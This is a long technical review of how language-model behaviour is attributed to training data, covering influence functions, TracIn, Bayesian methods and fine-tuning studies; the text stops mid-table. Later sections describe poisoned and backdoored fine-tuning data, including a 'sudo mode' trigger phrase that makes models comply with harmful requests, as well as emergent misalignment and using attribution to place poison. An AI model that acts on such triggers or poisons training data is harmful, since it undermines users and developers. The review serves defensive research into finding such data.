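# Attributing a language model's general capabilities to its pre-training data

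## What it means for training data to influence a model

Training data attribution measures how much particular pieces of training data contributed to a model's behaviour. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks every such measurement into three parts: the behaviour to explain, the unit of training data, and the measure that links the two. The behaviour can be a single answer or a skill that shows in thousands of answers. The unit can be a token, a document, a group of documents or a whole domain, such as all the computer code in a corpus, although the great majority of published work scores individual examples.

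### How a language model learns from text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers of which a current open model has several billion. The loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes slightly. At each training step, the software computes the gradient on a batch of text and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The final parameters combine the effects of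 all the batches and contain no record of which document caused which change.

Developers train a language model in phases. The first and longest, pre-training, uses a large general corpus. The Allen Institute for AI published the complete training data of its Olmo 3 models, so the size of each phase is known exactly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training text in 3.87 billion documents, about three quarters of it from web pages. "Midtraining" follows, on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and then a phase of 50 or 100 billion tokens trains the model to handle long documents. These three phases produce the base model and take over 90% of the computing effort.

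Fine-tuning then trains the base model on a much smaller set of chosen examples. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the version that reasons at length before answering used about 2.27 million examples. The version that answers directly used 2.15 million, plus about 260,000 prompts that each had a better and a worse answer. The phases overlap somewhat because the midtraining mix deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning like those used in fine-tuning.

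Pre-training uses far more tokens than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's training after the base model used 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of its pre-training corpus. A second open model in the same comparison had 8 trillion tokens of pre-training, 3.2 trillion in intermediate stages and 37.5 billion afterwards. Continued pre-training of an existing model can also take trillions of tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes using roughly 4 trillion for a model of 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion for one of 70 billion.

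### Removing, reweighting and replacing

A document influenced a model if the model would have come out differently had the training data differed in some stated way. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes influence as the change in the trained parameters, and therefore in the outputs, that would result from adding one more copy of an example to the dataset. Retraining on the altered data and comparing the two models would show this change, but doing so is prohibitively expensive for a large model, so most researchers in the field use estimates.

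The "stated way" matters more than it may seem. Let θ stand for the parameters at the end of training and f(θ) for the quantity of interest, for example the loss on a chosen question and answer. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish three counterfactuals:

- Removal. Take document z out of the corpus and train again, which gives parameters θ₋. The effect is f(θ₋) − f(θ). If f is a loss, a positive value means that the document had helped.
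- Reweighting. Keep z, but multiply its contribution to the training loss by 1 + ε, where ε is tiny. The effect is a slope, the derivative of f with respect to ε at ε = 0.
- Mixture replacement. Change the proportions of the corpus from w to w′, say with less web text and more code. The effect is f(θ(w′)) − f(θ(w)).

Two training runs on identical data can end with different parameters because their random starting values and the order of the documents differ. The effect of removing data should therefore be defined as an average over many runs.

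A small invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose three pages in a corpus state an obscure fact, and each page halves the model's remaining chance of getting it wrong, so that pages with a total weight of w leave an error rate of (1/2)^w. With all three pages, the model is right 87.5% of the time. Deleting one page lowers its accuracy to 75%, a loss of 12.5 points. Reducing the weight of one page by 1% instead lowers accuracy by about 0.087 points. Extrapolating linearly from that to full removal predicts a loss of 8.7 points, which is about 30% too small. Influence functions, the best-known family of estimates, use this kind of linear extrapolation. Replacing all three pages with recipes, as a change of mixture might, lowers accuracy by 87.5 points to zero, though adding up three single deletions would predict a loss of 37.5 points. Replacing them with three other pages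 that state the same fact leaves accuracy unchanged.

Real models follow no rule this neat, but the same point applies to pre-training. Matlin and colleagues write that an estimate for one action "does not license another", and that the replacement data and the training budget are part of the claim. Deleting a tenth of a corpus, for example, is a different experiment if the run gets shorter than if it stays the same length and repeats the remaining text more often.

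Most methods use the loss as f because it changes smoothly, but the loss can change when the meaning of the model's output doesn't. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that states the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If retraining without some source changed the answer to "3,475,000 meters", the loss on the original wording might rise sharply even though the claim was the same. If the answer became "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim itself would be less precise. They propose a measure that counts only changes in meaning.

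### Shaping an answer and supporting it

Worledge and colleagues also distinguish contributive attribution, the search for training data that shaped a model's output, from corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support what the output states. A corroborating source need not be in the training data or depend on the model. An atlas printed after the training run would support the statement that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, whoever or whatever wrote it. A contributing document has to come from the training data, and its importance can differ from one model to the next. It may also look irrelevant to a human reader. A model might learn the fact in large part from news reports with a Warsaw dateline or lists of foreign embassies that never state it, while any one page that does state it might add nothing the model had not already learned elsewhere.

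Ettinger and colleagues searched their midtraining data for leaked benchmark questions and ran the 100-billion-token stage both with and without the leaked material. GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it when trained without the leak. The makers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing and attributed it to a mismatch in format between the leaked copies and the test. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the model scored substantially lower after training on the cleaned data. The cause is uncertain, because the filter also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's training examples, and the score may have fallen because the model lost practice rather than memorised answers. A text search would have found matching documents for both benchmarks, but measuring their effect took a second training run.

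Researchers still use the term "training data attribution" loosely. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) uses it for ranking the documents that best support a response, which is corroboration by Worledge and colleagues' definitions. Its test narrows the gap between corroboration and influence. Li and colleagues continued the pre-training of each model on 3,537 fabricated encyclopaedia-style articles, whose contents the model could hardly have learned anywhere else. With an ordinary web corpus, a model may have learned a fact from documents other than the ones that best support its response.

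### Facts and general capabilities

A general capability, as a working definition, is an ability that shows across many tasks and inputs, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension, as opposed to recall of one fact. The field has no agreed definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on the foundations of AI evaluation, objects that evaluators treat benchmark scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) treats capabilities as hidden quantities that model size helps to predict and that test scores reflect with some measurement error. On either view, a good score on an algebra test is evidence of algebraic ability, but tracing the score to training data does not necessarily trace the ability.

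A query is the prompt and completion whose dependence on the training data is at issue. For the question "Which documents taught the model that Warsaw is the capital of Poland?", the obvious query is a prompt asking for the capital of Poland and the completion "Warsaw". Someone could at least begin to list candidate documents, though some of the influential ones may not mention the fact.

A general ability, such as solving linear equations, does not correspond to a single query. The equation 3x + 5 = 20 is one instance, and others use different numbers or appear as word problems about the price of cinema tickets. The researcher has to choose a set of instances, and a different set might point to different documents. The model may also have memorised the answers to a few common equations, in which case the data behind those answers reveals little about the general skill. No document contains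 the ability in the way that a page contains a fact. School textbooks are plausible sources, but so are physics notes, homework forums and program code that rearranges formulas, and each may supply a different part of the ability, such as the notation, the order of steps or the habit of treating both sides alike. Corroborative attribution offers little help because an ability is not a statement that a source can support.

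### Who wants to know

Developers who want to choose better training data often need to know what mixture to use. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens in different proportions, and fitted regressions to predict performance on each task from the mix. In models with one billion parameters, the resulting web-text mix improved average performance but reduced performance on 13 of 54 tasks. These experiments answer the mixture question fairly directly at small scale, but they don't show which documents within a topic were useful or why. Matlin and colleagues want to fill that gap by using attribution to identify properties of useful text that developers can then look for in new data. They also warn against simply giving more weight to text that was useful in the past, since text that helped to form an ability may add little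 once the model has it.

Worledge and colleagues argue that some applications require both kinds of attribution. For example, a lawyer who relies on a generated document wants sources that confirm it follows local law, and may also want to know which training documents it borrows from.

Attribution can also show developers what to leave out of the training data if they want a model without some hazardous knowledge or harmful habit. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to trace toxic language in a model of 160 million parameters. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the corpus reduced it by 33%, but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. Keeping the documents but suppressing particular tokens during pre-training worked far better, reducing toxicity between fourfold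 and tenfold. Attackers can use attribution too, to find where poisoned text would do the most damage.

Finally, authors and publishers have an interest in credit and payment. A payment scheme would have to find every contributing document and calculate the same shares each time, a stricter requirement than producing a few convincing examples.

### The obstacles

Five obstacles hinder all these uses for a pre-trained model. Some are engineering problems that money and hardware might solve, while others may be conceptual, because the question has no single answer.

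1. Cost and access. A method that compares a query with every training document has 3.87 billion of them to get through in the case of Olmo 3, and most developers do not release the corpus at all.
2. The training path. What a document contributes depends on what the model had already learned when it came up, and the finished parameters do not preserve that history.
3. Redundancy. Where many documents teach the same thing, the effect of each can be close to nil although the effect of the group is large.
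4. The choice of target. A general capability has to become a measurable quantity before anyone can attribute it, and there are many ways to do that.
5. The lack of a check. Retraining would test an estimate, but the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model alone took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and a fair test calls for many such runs.

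## How an influence function estimates the effect of one example

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every document in Olmo 3's pre-training corpus would take 3.87 billion training runs. An influence function estimates these effects using only the finished model. It uses calculus to work out which way the parameters would start to move if one example counted slightly more or less, and how that movement would change the loss on a query. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s, sometimes on datasets of only 24 points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

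### The derivation

Let z₁ to z_N be the training examples and L(z, θ) the loss on example z at parameters θ. The aim of training is to minimise the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Call the minimum θ*. The gradient of J is zero there because the pulls of all the examples on the parameters cancel out. Now add a small extra weight ε to one example, z, so that the quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) + εL(z, θ). The minimum moves to a new point, θ(ε), where the pulls cancel again:

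∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This equation holds for every small ε, so the derivative of its left-hand side with respect to ε must also be zero. At ε = 0 that derivative is

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss curves around the minimum. Multiplying through by its inverse gives the rate at which the parameters move:

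dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The loss on a query q changes because the parameters change, so the chain rule multiplies this movement by the query's own gradient:

dL(q)/dε = −∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Each example already has a weight of 1/N in the average, and removing z therefore means setting ε to −1/N. Multiplying the slope by that step gives the estimate:

(loss on q without z) − (loss on q with z) ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

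In this form, a positive score means that the example helped, since the loss on the query would rise without it. Papers differ on the sign, and Koh and Liang report the slope for adding weight, so their positive values mark harmful examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use the removal form, and *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also gives helpful examples positive scores. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, ask what would happen if the corpus contained one more copy of z. Because the estimated change is linear in ε, their estimate has the same size as the one for removal and the opposite sign.

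The rightmost factor in the product, ∇L(z), is the pull of the example on the parameters. A document that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, so its score is low however relevant it may look to a reader. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian converts the pull into a change in the parameters. Where the loss curves steeply, the parameters move less because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. A pull of 1 moves the parameters by 0.01 if the curvature is 100, and by 10 if it is 0.1. Multiplying by ∇L(q) then converts this movement into a change in the loss on the query.

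Koh and Liang tested what each factor contributes, using a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Leaving the inverse Hessian out of the formula made every training image of a 7 appear to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them did harm. When they left out the factor that reflects how badly the classifier did on each training image, the formula overestimated the influence of many images.

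Multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian once, rather than multiplying each training example's gradient by it, saves time. The result can then be used in a dot product with each training gradient. The difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which would have 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Koh and Liang used iterative methods that never write out the matrix. Even these methods are slow for large language models, so Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, an approximation that splits the matrix into small factors for each layer.

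### The mean of four numbers

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, which is its guess for every number, and its training set is 1, 2, 3 and 10. With a loss of ½(x − θ)², the best guess is the mean, 4. The gradient for a number x is θ − x, which is −6 for the 10. The curvature is 1 for every number, so H = 1. The formula gives dθ/dε = 6, so removing the 10 (ε = −1/4) should move the parameter by −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 would actually move it to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

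The estimate is too small because removing the 10 removes both its gradient and its contribution to the curvature, H. Only three of the four terms remain in the average, so H drops from 1 to 3/4, and the correct movement is 1.5 divided by 3/4, or 2. An influence function keeps H at 1, so it estimates a movement of 1.5.

Estimating the effect on a query's loss adds a second approximation. For a query value of 1, the query's gradient is 4 − 1 = 3, and the estimated change in its loss is (1/4) × 3 × (−6) = −4.5. The loss actually falls from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4, so the estimate is reasonable and correctly marks the 10 as harmful. For a query value of 3, the estimate is useless. The formula gives a change of −1.5, but the loss is 0.5 both before and after, because 3 is equally far from the old and new means. A straight-line estimate can't capture a loss that falls and then rises again as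 the mean moves.

Both problems shrink as the dataset grows. Repeating the four numbers makes the dataset larger while keeping the mean at 4, and the table shows the effect of removing one of the 10s.

| Numbers in the dataset | Actual fall in the mean | Estimated fall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.015038 | 0.015 | 0.000038 |
| 4 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

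The influence shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the error in proportion to 1/N². With 400 numbers, the estimate is close even for the query value of 3, with an estimated change in loss of −0.0150 and an actual change of −0.0149. For one document among billions, the straight-line approximation is therefore a minor concern. Random differences between training runs are a larger problem, because they would be much larger than the effect itself.

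### Assumptions and damping

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, that the Hessian is invertible there and that the change in the example's weight is small. All four assumptions hold for the mean of a large set of numbers. They also hold for logistic regression (a simple classifier) with a penalty on large parameters. Koh and Liang trained such a classifier on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it after removing, one at a time, each of the 500 images with the most influence on one test image. The estimated changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

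Koh and Liang also showed that such scores can help explain a model's errors. They trained a classifier on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital, after removing most of the children so that three of the remaining four were readmissions. The classifier then misclassified many children in the test set. Its parameters did little to reveal the reason, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang scored the training patients' influence on one of the errors, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

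Neural networks break the first three assumptions. Many settings of the parameters can fit the training data equally well. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum because, as Grosse and colleagues note, going further is expensive and can lead to overfitting. At the stopping point, the loss may be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others. *Steering by Influence* (2026) concludes that the classical formula is then undefined. Only the assumption of a small change becomes more plausible with scale, and only for single documents, because removing a tenth of a corpus is not a small change.

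The Hessian cannot always be inverted. Suppose the model in the example instead guesses the sum of two parameters, a + b. A sum of 4 fits the data best, so a = 4 and b = 0 fit exactly as well as a = 1 and b = 3. The curvature is zero along this line of equally good settings, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number, λ, to the curvature in every direction. This replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0.01, the formula works again and estimates the sum without the 10 at 2.507, almost the same as the earlier 2.5. With λ = 2, the estimate is 3.25, because the damping now resists changes to the sum as strongly as the data do. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving the parameters away from their trained values, so it changes the quantity being estimated by an amount that depends on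 the λ the researcher has to choose.

Most researchers now also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats those outputs as a linear function of the parameters. For the usual losses, this matrix never has negative curvature, so any positive λ makes it invertible.

Koh and Liang tried damping on a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. With λ = 0.01, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. This was encouraging, but the network was tiny and the test covered only the most influential images.

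### The dispute over fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger networks and got much worse results. They began with a network trained on measurements of iris flowers, which was small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it.

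For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network of about 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for one of 44,000 and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper image network. The pattern was less regular on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where some networks did better without weight decay. The correlation also varied widely with the choice of test image.

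Basu and colleagues' largest experiment used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a ResNet-50 of 25.5 million parameters. For two test images, the correlations were below 0.15. However, the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the model a little longer on all the data, the loss on one of these images fell by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of any single training image. They suggested measuring the effect of groups instead. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the cause of the fragility unclear and examined the validation procedures.

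Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered an explanation. They divided the mismatch between the estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from fresh random parameters, while the formula describes a movement away from the trained ones.
- Damping penalises that movement.
- Retraining without an example also finishes training that the original run had left incomplete.
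- The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
- Software only approximates the inverse.

Bae and colleagues measured each part of the mismatch on models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer language model. In the neural networks, most of the mismatch came from the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. In the language model, unfinished training contributed the most. The calculation errors, which come from the straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse, contributed much less.

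The mean example shows why unfinished training matters. Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 had stopped early, with the parameter at 5. Removing the 10 and training to the end moves the parameter to 2, a change of −3. But −1 of that change comes from finishing the training, which would have moved the parameter from 5 to 4 even with the 10 included. The influence formula, applied at 5, gives a change of −1.25. That estimate looks poor compared with −3, but −3 is not a fair measure of the 10's effect.

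### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained parameters, θˢ, and asks for the parameters that minimise the sum of three terms:

- the average difference between the model's new predictions on the training data and its old ones
- minus ε times the loss on z, which rewards the model for getting worse at z
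- (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖², which penalises distance from the trained parameters.

The proximal Bregman response function describes how the finished model would change if someone made it slightly worse at one example while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, close to what they were. "Bregman" refers to the measure of how much the predictions change, which is the amount by which the loss exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old predictions. For the losses in common use, minimizing this measure amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the original labels. "Proximal" refers to the penalty on moving the parameters away from their old values.

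In the example that stopped at 5, the response without damping is a move to about 3.33. This change of −1.67 is much closer than −3 to the formula's −1.25. For any network, the damped formula with the Gauss–Newton matrix gives the exact slope of this response at ε = 0. The new target is also defined for models that have many minima or have not converged, where the old formula has no clear meaning.

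Bae and colleagues used a handwritten-digit dataset to compare influence-function estimates with three ways of finding an example's effect. The table gives the estimates' correlation with each one for the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the example | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
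| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed 20 examples, one at a time, so the smaller correlations are hard to distinguish from zero and the differences between them mean little. The contrast with the last column is too large to dismiss for that reason, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52. The choice of examples may also explain part of the disagreement with the earlier results. Bae and colleagues chose examples at random, whereas Basu and colleagues tested the 40 with the highest scores and had found worse agreement among examples with ordinary scores. Basu and colleagues also reported that retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters gave similar results, but Bae and colleagues found that the gap between the two was one of the main sources of mismatch.

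*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the proximal Bregman response as a classical answer to the poor performance of the original formula. The original formula was meant to estimate what the model would be like if a document had never been in the corpus. The replacement instead takes the finished model as given, including everything the document helped it learn. Suppose an early page of worked algebra helped a model begin learning to solve equations, and later pages reinforced the skill. Making the finished model slightly worse at predicting that page, while holding its other predictions steady, would leave the skill almost intact. The page would therefore receive a low score, even if a model that had never seen it would have learned algebra later or less well.

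Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of parameters that together carry out a computation) or a wholesale reorganisation of how the model represents its input. They checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response but did not settle how well that response reflects the training they wanted to understand.

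How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. Bae and colleagues point out that the new target still works for finding mislabelled examples, where the user wants a list to inspect and doesn't need to know what retraining would do. Paying authors according to what a model would have lacked without their work requires the original target, as does supporting the claim that certain documents gave a model a general capability. A more accurate inverse Hessian would not help with either, because it would only bring the estimate closer to the new target.

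### Comparing gradients during training

The simplest way to avoid inverting the Hessian is to leave it out, as TracIn does. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. In its ideal form, TracIn adds up how much the loss on the query falls each time a training step uses example z. If each step uses one example, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that this approach keeps the training set fixed and divides the change in the query's loss among the examples, whereas the other definitions describe what would have happened with different data.

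For a small step of size η, the fall in the query's loss is approximately η × ∇L(q)·∇L(z). In a test on a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between this approximation and the actual changes. Recording every step is impractical in a long run, so the usual version adds up the same product at a few checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ × ∇L(q, θᵢ)·∇L(z, θᵢ)

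When computed from only the final checkpoint, this is the influence formula with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, up to a constant factor. Researchers often call that version gradient similarity.

Pruthi and colleagues argue that TracIn's measure is better when the data contain near-copies, because it credits each copy for the training steps that used it, even if deleting that copy alone would change nothing. However, the credit depends on the training run. If the model learns everything from the first copy, later copies reduce the loss very little and get almost no credit. A high TracIn score also doesn't imply that the model would have been worse without the example.

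Leaving out curvature also makes the estimate less accurate, as Koh and Liang's experiment with the 1s and 7s showed. Unusual examples with very large gradients can dominate the ranking, a problem that *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also describes. A common remedy is to scale every gradient to the same length, so that the score depends only on the angle between gradients.

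Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by giving 10% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and ranking all the images by their influence on their own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with fewer than half for influence functions and another method. These experiments used networks for small images, and the CIFAR-10 experiment used only the network's last layer. Sindlinger and colleagues later applied gradient similarity, with compressed gradients, to the pre-training of GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, but they scored a sample of about 5 million sentences for each model instead of the whole corpus.

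### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with sampling. The method makes many small random movements around the trained parameters, favouring settings with a low training loss and pulling the parameters back when they stray too far. At each setting, it records the loss on the training example and on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example helps the query. The score is the covariance between them, using the convention that positive means helpful.

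The method uses a result from statistical physics that the derivative of the average query loss with respect to an example's weight equals minus the covariance between the query loss and the example's loss. In the example of the four numbers, the data give θ a probability distribution that is a bell curve centred on 4 with a variance of 1/4. For the query value of 1, the covariance is −4.47, the classical formula gives −4.5, and the actual change is −4. Kreer and colleagues show that the main term of their score is the damped classical formula, where λ is the strength of the pull towards the trained parameters. The remaining terms reflect the shape of the loss beyond its curvature at one point.

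Kreer and colleagues tested their method's accuracy by retraining small image networks on many random subsets of CIFAR-10. It predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than gradient similarity. Their method did worse than EK-FAC on a 14-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned for the test. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling well in language models.

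Kreer and colleagues also applied the method to Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and found links between words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and between "3" and "three". In a separate test, they measured the compute needed for models up to this size, using 400 training sequences and 18 queries. For the largest models, their method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, which has to approximate the Hessian before it can score anything. The method can therefore run on models of this size, but its accuracy on them is unknown because Kreer and colleagues did not retrain any of them.

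In their conference slides of the same title, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the method's limits as about 50 million tokens of data and models of about 3 billion parameters, and describe how to choose the sampling settings as an open question. Fifty million tokens is less than 0.001% of Olmo 3's pre-training corpus. The test of how much computation the method needs used 2,000 samples of the parameters, and for each sample the model must process all the text being scored. Scoring the whole corpus this way would take hundreds of times as much computation as the original training run.

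## Why most studies attribute fine-tuning data

Scoring a pre-training corpus takes a lot of compute, and checking the scores by retraining takes far more, so most researchers develop and test attribution methods on fine-tuning data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 64,000 instruction-response pairs. Each run takes 500 steps of 128 pairs, and eight processors were enough for all the experiments. The table compares this setup with the pre-training of Olmo 3.

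| | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3.87 billion documents | 64,000 instructions with responses |
| Starting point | Random parameters | A finished base model, the same for every run |
| Parameters that change | All | All, or only a small set of added ones |
| Usual target | Abilities that show across many tasks | One trait, such as refusing a request |
| One retraining run | About 47 days on up to 1,024 processors (32-billion-parameter model) | 500 steps on eight processors |

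The shared starting point matters almost as much as the amount of compute, because it removes a large source of random differences between runs. Luo and colleagues also kept the examples in the same order, so most of the difference between two runs came from their change to the data.

Many researchers reduce the computation further with low-rank adapters (LoRA). A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to it. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, and together they hold about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. The Hessian for the layer becomes about a thousand times smaller, because its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. However, an influence score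 computed for the adapters gives no information about the documents that shaped the frozen weights.

Fine-tuning also lets researchers plant the cause of a behaviour, for example by mixing harmful examples into harmless ones, and then test whether an attribution method finds it. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* notes that existing benchmarks rely on deliberately poisoned datasets of this kind.

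### Choosing instruction data and finding harmful data

*LESS* (2024) selected instruction data for a particular task by estimating each candidate's influence on a few examples of that task and keeping the top 5%. Models trained on this selection scored 2 to 5 points higher than models trained on a random 5%, and often higher than models trained on the full dataset. Data selected using one model also worked well for training others. LESS more often chose examples that required the same kind of reasoning as the target task, whereas methods that compare texts usually chose examples on the same topic.

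These results show that influence estimates can help choose data. But a good selection can leave out many examples that would have worked equally well, so the results don't identify which examples gave an existing model its ability.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, looked for the data behind unwanted behaviour. An ordinary influence function takes the loss on one query as its target, and the highest scores often go to texts that merely share words with the query. Kowal and colleagues used a direction inside the model instead. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, and some traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. If v is the direction for "evil" and a(x) is the activations for a prompt x, then v·a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. Up to its sign, the score of a training example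 z becomes

∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the usual formula with the gradient of the trait in place of the gradient of the query's loss.

The main test was on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves were objectionable opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to arithmetic problems. They fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with LoRA, ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. Another language model then rated how evil the answers were. Removing those examples lowered the rating substantially in every setting, and Concept Influence always did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on the whole insecure-code mixture gave an evil score of about 1%, while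 training on only its most influential part gave a score about ten times as high.

Kowal and colleagues also derived faster methods by dropping parts of the formula. Replacing both the Hessian and the link between the two texts' activations with identity matrices leaves only the product of v and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The fastest method, the vector filter, drops that gradient too and only measures how far the example's activations lie along v. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to approximate the Hessian. But it sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were unlike the test questions, as with the arithmetic mistakes.

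The vector filter did best in a more realistic test. Fine-tuning a base model on a public collection of human-written conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When Kowal and colleagues kept only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest, the instruction-following score was still 67 and the evil score was 0.8. This is a good result for data cleaning but weaker evidence for attribution, because the filter finds text that resembles a trait and doesn't estimate how the model would behave if it hadn't been trained on that text.

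### Where influence functions fail

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They used LoRA to fine-tune chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, and compared three gradient-based influence estimates with representation similarity, which ranks training examples by how closely their activations match the test example's.

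One task was to find 20 harmful requests and answers in a mixed dataset. Training Llama 2 on harmful examples alone raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 0.24% to 91%, while harmless examples had almost no effect. The harmful examples as a group therefore clearly caused the behaviour. Another task was to match test examples with training examples of the same class. A third used backdoors, which are trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" that make a model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often each approach ranked the right kind of example first for Llama 2.

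| Task | Three influence estimates | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems, 10 classes | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, 1 trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
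| Backdoors, 5 triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

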